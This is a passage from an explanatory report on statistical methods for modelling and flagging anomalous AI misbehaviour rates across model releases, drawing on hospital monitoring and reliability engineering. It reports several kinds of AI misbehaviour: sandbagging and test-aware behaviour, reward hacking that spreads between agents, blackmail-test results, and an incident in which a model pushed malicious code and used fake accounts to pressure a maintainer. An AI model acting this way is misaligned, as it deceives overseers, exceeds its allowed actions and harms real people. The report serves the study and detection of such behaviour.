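A contributor here is a Hugging Face account, further divided by whether the model and its base are still available, which is not quite the same as a developer. The 9% also comes from capability scores, so it doesn't show how much developers differ in risk. In another regression, with further adjustment for model size and post-training, contributors explain only 3.0% of the variance in estimated ability.

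The results for model size are more useful for choosing a capability measure. Larger models score higher on average, but the slope varies a lot between benchmarks, contributors and architectures. Hardy and colleagues measure the slope's consistency with a reliability index, which is the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. For raw scores the index is 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes is 94% of their average. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative.

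Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general factor, a single underlying ability inferred from answers across all six benchmarks. The reliability of its slope on model size was 0.97. They warn that this figure is not directly interchangeable with the 0.53, which reflects differences between benchmarks, contributors and other groups. The 0.97 comes from refitting the regression to different samples of questions, so it shows that the slope depends little on which questions are in the test. It does not show that size helps every developer's models equally.

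Even so, a general factor based on several benchmarks is probably a better capability measure for a risk regression than a single exam, because noise in a predictor usually flattens its slope.

Even 4,000 entries were too few for the fullest version of the analysis, which estimated how much baseline scores varied, how much slopes varied and how the two were correlated for each of 14 groupings. This version raised the contributor share to 12%, but the fit was singular, so Hardy and colleagues set the correlations to zero in their main analysis and report the fuller version only in an appendix. A risk analyst with 40 models would probably have to simplify much further.

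### Which terms to keep

With ten to 40 models, an analyst has to leave some terms out of the full equation. A reasonable order of priority, with the most important terms first, is:

| Priority | Term | When to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall level, individual model effect and test-item effect | Always. The item effect depends on the number of scenarios, not the number of models |
| 2 | One capability slope | Almost always, unless the models are all about equally capable |
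| 3 | Developer effect with a half-normal prior | With four or more developers. With fewer, try several fixed values of σd |
| 4 | One recipe coefficient with a mild prior | When the data include matched siblings |
| 5 | Average capability of each developer's models | When companies differ clearly in average capability. If it is left out, check the slope against a fixed-effects fit |
| 6 | Family effect | When several families have at least two models each and some developers have more than one family |
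| 7 | Slopes that vary by group, recipe interactions and a descent tree | Only with far more models, or with siblings trained for the purpose |

The individual model effect takes priority over the developer effect because leaving it out treats every run as independent evidence. The developer effect stays in even when its spread, σd, can hardly be estimated from the data, because removing it means assuming that σd is zero.

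Leaving out the family effect does less harm, because most of its variance moves into the individual model effect. With the invented spreads used earlier, 0.4 for families and 0.5 for models, the model spread would rise to about √(0.16 + 0.25) = 0.64. Forecasts for a new family would keep about the right width, but the regression would treat models in the same family as more independent than they are. An analyst whose 20 models include ten fine-tuned versions of one base model should therefore keep the family effect or use only one or two of the ten.

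## How does the model flag a new release as anomalous?

The model flags a release as anomalous when its measured rate lies outside the range that the fitted regression predicts for it. This range comes from the predictive distribution, which has some width because releases with the same capability, developer and recipe can still differ, and because the result of a short test depends partly on chance. Nobody appears to have published such flags for AI risk rates. The method comes mainly from hospital monitoring, where analysts decide which death or infection rates are too high to be explained by ordinary variation.

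### The procedure

1. The analyst fits the regression to every model except the new release.
2. The program draws one complete set of values for the general level, the slope, the group effects and the spreads.
3. It draws a deviation *m* for the new model from Normal(0, σm). If the developer or family is not in the data, it draws an effect for that too.
4. It converts the sum to a rate and simulates as many runs as the evaluator made of the real release.
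5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
6. The analyst counts how often the simulated release had at least as many bad runs as the real one. This share is the tail probability, and a value below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 2.5%, raises a flag.

Leaving the new release out of the fit matters most when its developer has few other models. In the earlier example of an untested developer, the regression attributed most of the excess log-odds to the developer and only 0.36 to the model. The release would look ordinary if judged by that 0.36, because it had already raised the estimate for its developer.

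Each repeat should also draw new values for the spreads, because using a single best estimate would make the predictive distribution too narrow.

### Twelve bad runs in 100

Suppose the same invented release, with expected log-odds of −3.0 for its capability, comes from a developer with several tested models. The developer effect estimated from those models is −0.4, with a standard error of 0.3. The expected log-odds are then −3.4, a rate of 3.2%. The trend line (the general level plus the slope on capability) is uncertain by 0.25.

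The sources of variation are independent, so their variances add up:

| | Known developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the 100 runs | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Differences between individual models | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Developer effect | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Trend line | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Total variance | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.88 |
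| Expected log-odds | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| Observed log-odds | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Standard deviations above expectation | 2.0 | 1.15 |

The result is fairly surprising for the known developer but unremarkable for an unknown one, because an unknown developer has a higher expected rate and its own effect could fall anywhere in a wide range.

A test that ignored the variation between models would make 12 bad runs in 100 look much more anomalous, at about 5 standard deviations above the expected count. It would assume that every release from this developer had a true rate of exactly 3.2%, which gives an expected count of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8.

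The table uses the normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts. Simulating the binomial counts directly gives a tail probability of 2.8% for the known developer and about 14% for the unknown one, compared with 2.3% and 12.5% from the approximation. With a 2.5% threshold, the known developer's release would be flagged under the approximation but not under the simulation, where a flag requires 13 bad runs. A result this close to the threshold should get the same follow-up whether or not it is flagged, so evaluators should publish the tail probability as well as the verdict.

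How anomalous a release looks also depends on how much individual models usually differ (σm). The known developer's release would be 2.4 standard deviations above expectation if σm were 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 1.5 if it were 0.8.

The uncertainty of the trend line grows with distance from the models in the data. Its variance is

SE(a)² + (x − x̄)² × SE(b)²

where SE means standard error and x̄ is the average capability. If the level is uncertain by 0.15 and the slope by 0.1, a release two units above average has a variance of 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625, as in the table. For a release four units above average, it would be 0.1825. With the same expected rate, 12 bad runs would then be only 1.8 standard deviations high. The most capable releases are usually at the edge of the data, so they are the hardest to flag.

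### Unusual compared with what?

The table's two columns compare the release's rate with different baselines. The unknown-developer calculation tests whether the rate is unusual for a model of this capability, whoever made it, and the known-developer calculation tests whether it is unusual for this company. An analyst can make similar comparisons with the release's family or recipe.

Suppose earlier models in the release's family were 0.5 above the developer's usual level, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Or suppose the release had a kind of reinforcement learning that adds 0.9 to the log-odds, with an uncertainty of 0.4. Adding each of these separately to the known-developer calculation gives:

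| Is the rate unusual for the release's... | Expected rate | Standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
| capability? | 4.7% | 1.15 |
| capability and developer? | 3.2% | 2.0 |
| capability, developer and family? | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| capability, developer and recipe? | 7.6% | 0.6 |

A release whose risk rate is unusual for its developer but normal for its training recipe suggests that the developer has adopted a training method known to increase risk. If the rate is unusual for the recipe too, there is probably another cause, such as a fault in the training data or in the test.

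Adding terms to the regression, such as one for training recipe, can make a bad result look normal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate is far above that of its sibling DeepSeek-V3, but it might not stand out among models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o3. People using R1-Zero would still face the high rate. An analyst should therefore report the comparisons side by side and choose the main one before seeing the result.

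### Outliers and extremes in hospital monitoring

Hospital statisticians have had to define "unusual" performance while accepting that hospitals differ. In *A hierarchical modelling framework for identifying unusual performance in health care providers*, Ohlssen, Sharples and Spiegelhalter (2007) use the distribution of random effects as the null hypothesis, the assumption under test. That distribution includes ordinary differences between hospitals, so they see little point in testing whether a particular hospital is above or below average.

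Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, compare three tests. Applied to the known developer's release, they give:

| Test | Question | Result for 12 bad runs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Common mean | Could luck in the runs alone explain the result? | About 1 chance in 10,000 |
| Outlier | Could an ordinary release from this developer produce it? | 2.8% |
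| Extreme | How likely is the true rate to exceed a chosen limit? | About 41% for a limit of 10% |

The model flags a release as anomalous when the outlier test shows that it doesn't fit the regression. An extreme release may fit the regression and still have an unacceptable rate, and an outlier may have a rate low enough to accept.

For the extreme test, Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend setting the limit at an external target or a high percentile. They criticise several studies that used the average, because a large hospital will nearly always be clearly above or below it. AI tests have the same problem. If the regression predicts a rate of 4.7% and a model's true rate is 6%, the model is only 0.25 above the prediction in log-odds, half the usual deviation between models. Yet 2,000 runs would normally be enough to show that it is above average.

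Software can cause this mistake without the analyst noticing. In the example, the known developer's release gets a pooled estimate of −2.26, which is 1.14 above the expected −3.4. Two standard errors are available for that gap:

- The diagnostic standard error measures how far the pooled estimates of ordinary releases usually fall from the expected value. Here it is 0.57, and 1.14/0.57 gives the same 2.0 as before.
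- The comparative standard error measures how far the pooled estimate is likely to be from the model's true log-odds. Here it is 0.28, and 1.14/0.28 is 4.1.

Only the diagnostic version tests for outliers. Jones and Spiegelhalter warn that some programs report the comparative one by default.

Their worked examples show how much the choice of test matters. For *Clostridium difficile* infections in 163 English hospital trusts, ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences rather than luck, was 0.87. The common-mean test put many trusts outside its limits, while the outlier test put the vast majority inside. Testing whether each trust was above or below average gave almost the same limits as the common-mean test, so it hardly corrected for the differences between trusts.

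For deaths after heart bypass surgery in 37 New York hospitals, ρ was only 0.17. New York State had adjusted the figures with a detailed model of each patient's risk, which left little unexplained variation between hospitals. The outlier test's limits were therefore not much wider than the common-mean test's. One hospital with unusually low mortality fell outside both sets of limits, but the above-or-below-average test did not flag it.

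In the invented AI example, the share is about 0.8, close to that in the infection data. Better predictors would lower it. For example, if a better measure of capability explained some of the differences between models, σm would fall and the same excess would be easier to detect.

### Outliers that hide themselves

An unusual model in the older data makes later unusual models harder to detect, because it inflates the estimated spread. Suppose nine models have deviations with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tenth lies 2.5 above their average, or 5 standard deviations. If the analyst includes the tenth model in the estimate, the standard deviation rises to 0.92 and the average also moves up. That model, or a later release with the same deviation, is then only 2.4 standard deviations above the average.

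This effect, called masking, is severe in small groups. If the average and standard deviation are calculated from ten values, none of those values can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average. With four values, the limit is 1.5. A test that includes all four developers in both calculations can therefore never flag one of them at the usual threshold of 2, however bad its models are.

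Fitting the regression without the new release prevents that release from masking itself, but doesn't help if another release with the same fault is already in the data. For hospital work, Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend robust methods such as Winsorisation, which limits the influence of the most extreme values by pulling them in before estimating the spread. If Winsorisation replaced the deviation of 2.5 with the next-highest value, say 0.8, the standard deviation would be 0.53 and the tenth model would again be about 4.5 standard deviations out.

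Another option is to draw the model effects from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, such as Student's t, or from a mixture of two normals. *Flexible random-effects models using Bayesian semi-parametric models* (2007) instead estimates the shape of the distribution from the data. In the hospital data, this method can pick out clusters of unusual hospitals, which is useful when several outliers mask one another. A few dozen AI models are probably too few to estimate the shape this way, so a t-distribution or Winsorisation seems more practical.

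A rate as high as Claude Opus 4's on the blackmail test would strongly affect an ordinary estimate of the spread but barely change a robust one, such as a Winsorised estimate. The robust estimate is better for spotting the next unusual release, but it could be too optimistic for forecasting how bad releases can get, because such a rate has already occurred once and could recur.

### False alarms

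An evaluator who checks many releases will raise some flags by chance. With 20 releases, five behaviours each and a threshold of 2.5%, there are 100 tests, and 100 × 0.025 = 2.5 false flags on average even if nothing is wrong. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 92%. The five behaviours are probably related, so false flags tend to occur together in the same release, although the average is still 2.5. Several flags for one release are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the behaviours were independent.

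Ohlssen and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which is whether a hospital is worse than the worst one expected in an ordinary group. If 20 ordinary releases are tested for one behaviour, the chance that at least one has a tail probability of 2.8% or lower is about 43%. So the release with 12 bad runs would be no cause for alarm if it were only the worst of 20.

Some statisticians have argued that shrinkage makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary. Jones and Spiegelhalter disagree when the aim is to identify unusual hospitals, and advise controlling an error rate such as the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method ranks the tail probabilities from lowest to highest and compares the *k*-th with k × q/100, where *q* is the acceptable share of false flags and 100 is the number of tests. Suppose *q* is 10% and the five lowest values are:

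| Rank | Tail probability | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

If no later value falls below its limit, only the two lowest raise flags. A plain 2.5% threshold would have flagged all five.

Flags are also common in real hospital monitoring. *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals* (Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker, 2007) describes a system that tracks 31 clinical indicators in the 87 largest hospitals in Queensland, Australia. Within three years, about a third of the hospitals had at least one flag at the lowest alarm level (30%). Such a system is useful only if a flag leads to an inquiry rather than directly to a penalty.

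Ohlssen and colleagues recommend an exploratory search for unusual hospitals, then a detailed model that is robust to outliers, and then confirmation. For an AI release, confirmation would mean new runs, preferably on new scenarios. The analyst should judge the release by the new runs alone, because the original result was singled out partly for being high.

Suppose 40 of 400 new runs of the example release are bad. This 10% rate leaves little doubt that the true rate is well above the expected 3.2%. But the observed rate is only 1.8 standard deviations above the expected one, so the release could still be an ordinary member of a varied group.

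### Missed alarms

The predictive distribution is so wide that the model can fail to flag a release with a serious problem. In the example, the model flags a release from the known developer if at least 13 of 100 runs are bad. If the release's true rate is 10%, three times the expected rate, the chance of a flag is 20%. At a true rate of 15%, the chance is 75%.

Even with unlimited runs, the release would raise a flag only if its true rate exceeded 10.4%, because ordinary differences between models account for any lower rate. For a release from an unknown developer, the threshold would be about 20%.

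Suspiciously good results are even harder to detect. A model that recognises the test and behaves better during it would have an unusually low rate of bad runs, so an analyst may want to check the lower tail too. But under the regression, the known developer's release has an 8% chance of no bad runs in 100, which is too high for a flag. The chance of no bad runs in 200 is 1.8%.

Testing each release individually can miss a shift that affects a whole generation of models. Suppose eight developers each release a model with log-odds 0.8 above expectation, perhaps because all have adopted a similar kind of training. If the expected rate is 3.2%, the true rate would be 6.9%. With a predictive standard deviation of 0.71 for each, every release is only 1.1 standard deviations above expectation, so none is flagged.

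Testing the average excess of the eight releases works better. The luck, model and developer errors are independent across releases, so averaging divides their summed variance by eight, to 0.054. All eight releases share the trend error, so its variance stays at 0.0625. The standard deviation of the average is √(0.054 + 0.0625) = 0.34, which puts the average excess of 0.8 at 2.3 standard deviations, with a tail probability of about 1%. An analyst who treated all the errors as independent would get 3.2 standard deviations and be too confident.

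Refitting the regression with each new generation can hide a gradual rise. If the log-odds rise by 0.5 a year and the analyst updates the general level every year, each year's releases are only 0.5 above their predictions. After four years a rate of 3.2% has become about 20%, possibly without a single flag. The capability slope can also hide a rise, because if more capable models have misbehaved more in the past, the regression predicts a high rate for the next, more capable model. Comparing new releases with an old, unchanged fit would reveal the gradual rise.

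### Do the predictions hold for new models?

A tail probability is only as reliable as the predictive distribution used to calculate it, so the analyst needs to test the regression by removing some models from the data, fitting it to the rest and predicting the removed models' results. About 95% of those results should fall inside their 95% intervals. If far fewer do, the regression will flag too many releases. If all of them do in a large test, the intervals may be too wide to flag any.

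Which models the analyst removes determines what the test can show:

- Removing one model at a time is the easiest test, because its siblings stay in the data. It checks predictions for another model from a familiar family.
- Removing all of a developer's models checks predictions for a company that is new to the data, and so tests whether σd is about right.
- Removing every model released after a certain date checks whether the trend continues. It is closest to what an evaluator does in practice, and the only one of these tests that could reveal a shift across a whole generation.

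With few models, none of these tests is very precise. If 20 held-out releases have correct 95% intervals, there is a 36% chance that all 20 fall inside and a less than 2% chance that four or more fall outside. Four misses would be a clear warning. But if the intervals covered only 80% of releases, there would still be a 7% chance of at most one miss. These figures also assume that misses are independent. Five models from one company may all miss in the same direction because of one wrong developer effect, and should then count as little more than one miss.

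No one appears to have published a hold-out test of a hierarchical regression of AI risk rates. Wang and colleagues' audit gives a hint of what a test split by date might find, because a capability slope for misalignment fitted to the audit's original set of models might have predicted the models added later poorly.

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep et al., 2024) predicted large models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks from their size and amount of training data. It gave each model family its own starting level on a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, but used the same slopes for size and training data in every family. For each family in turn, the researchers fitted *Sloth* to that family's smallest model and the other families' models, then predicted the scores of the family's larger models. *Sloth* was often more accurate than simpler methods, including one that predicted each benchmark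 separately from total training compute.

Maia Polo and colleagues treated base models and their instruction-tuned versions as separate families. When they tested one, they removed the other from the data so that the test wouldn't be too easy. But they kept the smallest model in the tested family, which let them estimate the family's level. They list as a main limitation that their method usually needs results from at least one model in the family.

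A simpler version of the model gives all families the same starting level, so it can make predictions for a completely new family. On some benchmarks, its errors were similar to those of the fuller version, so family does not always matter much for capability. Assuming the same for misbehaviour would be risky, because models of similar capability can differ widely in it.

*Sloth* gave only single predicted values, which are not enough to calculate a tail probability. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (December 2025) adds prediction intervals, using a procedure that closely resembles the one for anomaly flags. The framework treats the family's level as a random effect. The procedure draws values for the regression's parameters, then a level for the family given its known results, then a score for the model being predicted. It repeats this many times, and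 the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

The researchers tested this on larger models left out of the fit, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores. Their width came mainly from variation between models that the regression could not explain, so better parameter estimates would not have narrowed them much.

That is encouraging for a new model from a known family, but it doesn't test predictions for unseen families, because the data included smaller models from the same families. The full dataset had 285 models from 170 families, while a risk dataset might have 40 models. Benchmark scores also average over many questions and usually rise smoothly with size, whereas misbehaviour can appear suddenly when a company changes its training.

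### Flagging a jump in capability

A release can have normal risk rates for its capability and still be surprisingly capable. Anthropic introduced a check for surprising capability in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The check was meant to detect whether AI progress was speeding up, which Anthropic would treat differently if AI systems were causing the speedup.

The check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes only those of its own models that set a new high when released, plots their scores against time, and fits one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the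 earlier one, so a ratio of 2 would mean that progress had doubled in speed.

Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before the new one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so all three breakpoints suggested faster progress, but the size of the speedup depended on which one was used. Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, though the error bars were large.

Anthropic also refitted its index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a jump when it first appears. A risk regression could use the same check, which is hold-out by date, to find out how often it would have flagged past releases.

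The slope test has some of the same weaknesses as a risk regression. The trend line is based on only a few models. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. Anthropic's greatest concern is that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower that score. The result is a ratio of slopes, not a tail probability, so it doesn't show how often ordinary variation would produce a bend this large.

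In a separate comparison using about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. This supports the view that Mythos Preview was a real jump in at least one area. But without an estimate of how far models usually stray from the trend, it is hard to tell whether a seven-month lead is unusual.

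Neither a bend in the trend nor a high risk rate shows its cause, so Anthropic looked for the cause of the bend by interviewing the people behind the main advances. It concluded that they had made those advances without much help from AI. It also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview gave them about a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power. It decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

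The analyst should check a release's capability before its risk rate, because a jump in capability widens the predictive distribution and could make a high rate look normal.

### Unusual answers behind an ordinary rate

A count of bad runs doesn't show which scenarios they came from. Two models might each give harmful answers to 12 of 100 requests, but the first model's 12 could be requests that elicit harmful answers from nearly every model, while the second's are requests that almost all models refuse. A regression on counts would treat the two models alike, although the second model's pattern is much more unusual.

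Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, developed tests for such patterns from the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from human exams. For each model and question, it estimates

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on the trait that the benchmark measures, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates models with high and low levels. A model with a high θ should pass the easy questions and fail mainly on hard ones. The person-fit test measures how improbable the whole set of answers is for a model at its estimated level.

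The researchers used this test to look for sandbagging, which here means acting more cautiously because of an evaluation. They told models in a hidden instruction that they were under evaluation and should be as careful as possible. Some instructions applied to every question, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the cutoff so that the test would also flag 10% of 171 models without such instructions:

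| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 |
| Questions with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| Every question | 11 of 31 |

The test works well when a model changes only some of its answers, because the changed answers don't fit the rest. But a model that becomes more cautious on every question looks like a safer model. To catch this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave the models a 40-question test and compared the result with each model's earlier level. This flagged 84% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every question. The two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs in all three groups.

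The comparison with an earlier level needs a trusted record of the same model. A new release has no such record, so the rate predicted by the regression would have to replace it, and that prediction is far less certain than a past measurement.

The 10% false-alarm rate is also high for routine use. Suppose 10 of 200 models sandbag on selected questions. The person-fit test would catch about nine of them but would flag 19 of the 190 honest models, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more sandbagging.

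Another test compares individual answers with stored ones to check whether an online service is still running the same model. The researchers collected answers from 16 services again, using 500 questions each, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's answers disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The researchers estimated that only 2.0% disagreement was likely without a real change. But repeated collections on TruthfulQA typically disagreed on 25% of the questions because small differences in wording could change the score, so the evidence of a change may be weaker than the 2.0% suggests.

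This kind of check matters for the regression because a developer may alter a model after the evaluator tests it. The recorded rate would then apply to a version that no longer exists.

The models in these experiments sandbagged only when instructed to. The researchers expect a model trained to evade detection to be harder to catch, because it could spread its changes more carefully across questions. A summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* adds that future models will need their own calibration and validation, because the estimated difficulties come from this particular set of models. Later models may all pass a question that separated the models of 2026 well.

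## What can a risk assessment take from the fitted rates?

An assessor can use the fitted rates to get a distribution of plausible risk rates for a new release, then use that distribution to estimate how much harm the release may do. The distribution describes behaviour in tests, so the assessor has to adjust it before applying it to real use.

### Precedents in reliability engineering

Nuclear safety analysts need to know how often a pump at a particular plant will fail, but that plant may have recorded very few failures, so they also use records from other plants with similar but not identical equipment. *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (Kaplan, 1983) combines these records by applying Bayes' theorem twice. The analyst first works out a generic distribution of failure rates from the other plants' records, then narrows it using the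 specific machine's record. An AI evaluator can likewise work out a generic distribution from older models and narrow it using the new release's test runs.

Hard drives are a closer parallel because new products keep replacing old ones. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analysed a storage company's records of 504,624 drives from 99 drive models, with 31,881 failures. They predict a drive model's failure rate from its manufacturer, capacity, year of introduction and whether it contains helium, and then give each drive model its own deviation. The estimated rate, relative to a reference drive of the same age, is

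(1.32 + D) / (1.32/μ + M)

*D* is the number of failures so far, *M* is the number the reference drive would have had in the same service, and μ is the relative rate predicted from the manufacturer and the other features. The 1.32 reflects how much drive models vary. This is partial pooling again, so a drive model with no record gets μ, with the full spread of drive models around it. For one 3 TB Seagate model, μ was 2.86, but 1,708 failures raised the estimate to 6.87.

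The spread was essential for new drive models. Over nine yearly tests, the single best guesses for these models totaled 769 failures, but only 126 occurred. Most of the error came from two Seagate models in 2020, which had 43 failures against a predicted 587. The wide distribution still scored better than any single-number forecast.

Failure rates also varied from year to year. When the regression ignored this variation, ranges meant to contain 95% of the failure counts contained only 44%, across 169 well-observed combinations of drive model and year. The ranges contained 92% when Amer and Long allowed for changes across the whole fleet and for good and bad years of individual drive models. A risk regression probably needs a similar term for each generation of AI models, although a few dozen models give little basis for estimating it.

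The comparison with drives has limits. The drive records cover 2.0 million drive-years of real service, whereas most data on AI misbehaviour come from short tests. Drive models stay in service for years, but AI companies often replace a model within months and change the training at the same time. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with drives.

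The two fields share a selection problem. Amer and Long assume that a drive model's failure rate doesn't affect whether it appears in the data, but note that this could be wrong if the company buys fewer drives after bad early results. Similarly, an AI company may retrain a model that tests badly instead of releasing it. Released models would then vary less than the candidates an evaluator sees before release, so a spread fitted to released models would be too small for those candidates.

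### The typical rate and the mean rate

In the invented example, an untested release from an unknown developer has expected log-odds of −3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The median rate over all possible releases is therefore 4.7%, but the mean is 6.1%. The mean is higher because, in this range, a step up in log-odds changes the rate more than an equal step down. One standard deviation up raises the rate by 5.1 percentage points, to 9.8%, while one standard deviation down lowers it by only 2.5 points, to 2.2%.

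A calculation of expected harm has to use the mean rate. If a company gives the release 10,000 tasks a year, it should expect about 610 bad runs. The typical rate would give 470, which is more than a fifth too low.

The gap between the typical rate and the mean rate grows with the spread between developers. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical rate would still be 4.7%, but the mean would be 9.7%. Uncertainty about the spread therefore makes expected harm uncertain, even if the assessor is sure about the typical model. A prior that forces the spread towards zero would make the estimate of expected harm too low.

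Even the mean is not enough for some questions. Suppose the assessor wants the chance of at least one bad run in ten. The typical rate gives 38% and the mean rate gives 46%, but the correct answer is 42%, because all ten runs come from the same release and share one unknown rate. The assessor can estimate this chance by repeatedly drawing a rate from the distribution and simulating ten runs at that rate.

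### The rate inside a larger risk model

A rate of misbehaviour is only one part of a risk estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three things: how often a dangerous sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that results. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
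2. Break each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that should track the effect of AI.
5. Ask experts how those indicators change each parameter.
6. Combine the parameters by simulation into a distribution of total harm.

Murray and colleagues apply the method in detail to people who use AI for cyberattacks. The parameters include the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage from a successful attack. They rely on experts because there is little data on harm that AI has caused. They also intend the method to cover loss of control over AI.

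For harm that starts with the AI model itself, the fitted regression could replace expert judgement on one parameter, the chance that the model takes the harmful step when it has the opportunity. Suppose the company's checks miss 10% of the bad runs in the 10,000 tasks, and each missed run costs $2,000. The expected yearly loss is

10,000 × 6.1% × 10% × $2,000 = $122,000

The 95% range for the release's rate is about 1% to 19%, so uncertainty about the rate alone gives a range of roughly $20,000 to $370,000. A full simulation would also draw the miss rate and the cost from distributions.

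Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the factors vary independently, which may be false. Suppose half of all possible releases cheat in 2% of runs and evade the checks in 5% of those cases, while the other half cheat in 10% of runs and evade the checks in 15% of those cases. The average rates are 6% and 10%, so their product is 0.6%. The true average rate of undetected cheating is 0.8% of runs, because the releases that cheat more often also evade the checks more often.

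This kind of data can't show that a disaster is very rare. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. An AI model with 400 clean test runs could still have a risk rate of about one in 130. To claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, an assessor would also need strong evidence about what happens after a bad action, such as whether safeguards stop it from doing damage.

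### From tests to real use

Test designers choose tasks that give a model an incentive to misbehave, and most real tasks may offer none. If only one real task in 50 contains a loophole, and the model never cheats without one, a cheating rate of 6.1% on tasks with loopholes means cheating on 0.12% of all tasks. The loss calculated above would then be 50 times too high.

Test conditions can also differ from those of a released product. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute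 flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports ten such runs out of 122 across all the models. The test was run with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so 9 in 43 does not estimate the rate for a public product with those safeguards on.

An assessor can represent the gap between test and use with another term:

log-odds in use = log-odds in the test + δ

With no data on δ, the assessor might centre it on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This would widen the 95% range for the invented release from 1–19% to 0.4–37% and raise the mean to 8.3%. The assessor could estimate how large δ usually is from older models that have counts from both tests and monitored use.

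Models that recognise tests create a harder problem, because δ may then change from one generation to the next. Suppose an older model recognises 20% of its test runs and its successor recognises 60%. Both misbehave in 10% of the runs they don't recognise and in none of the others. The measured rates are 8% and 4%, so the regression would estimate that the successor's training halved the risk, although both models would misbehave equally often in real use.

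Something like this may have happened with recent Claude models. In follow-up experiments on the July incident, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A regression on the attack counts can't separate these explanations, because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both training and test awareness.

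Awareness can also raise a measured rate, since a model that thinks nobody real is involved may behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, so an assessor should still count such runs as bad.

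More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably tell apart from real deployment data. But even a realistic test covers only the situations its designers thought of.

### Runs that influence one another

The regression treats each run as separate, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat shown as accepted in the team's shared record.

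The size of the change depended on the model:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | +3.4 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | +1.9 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | +4.1 |

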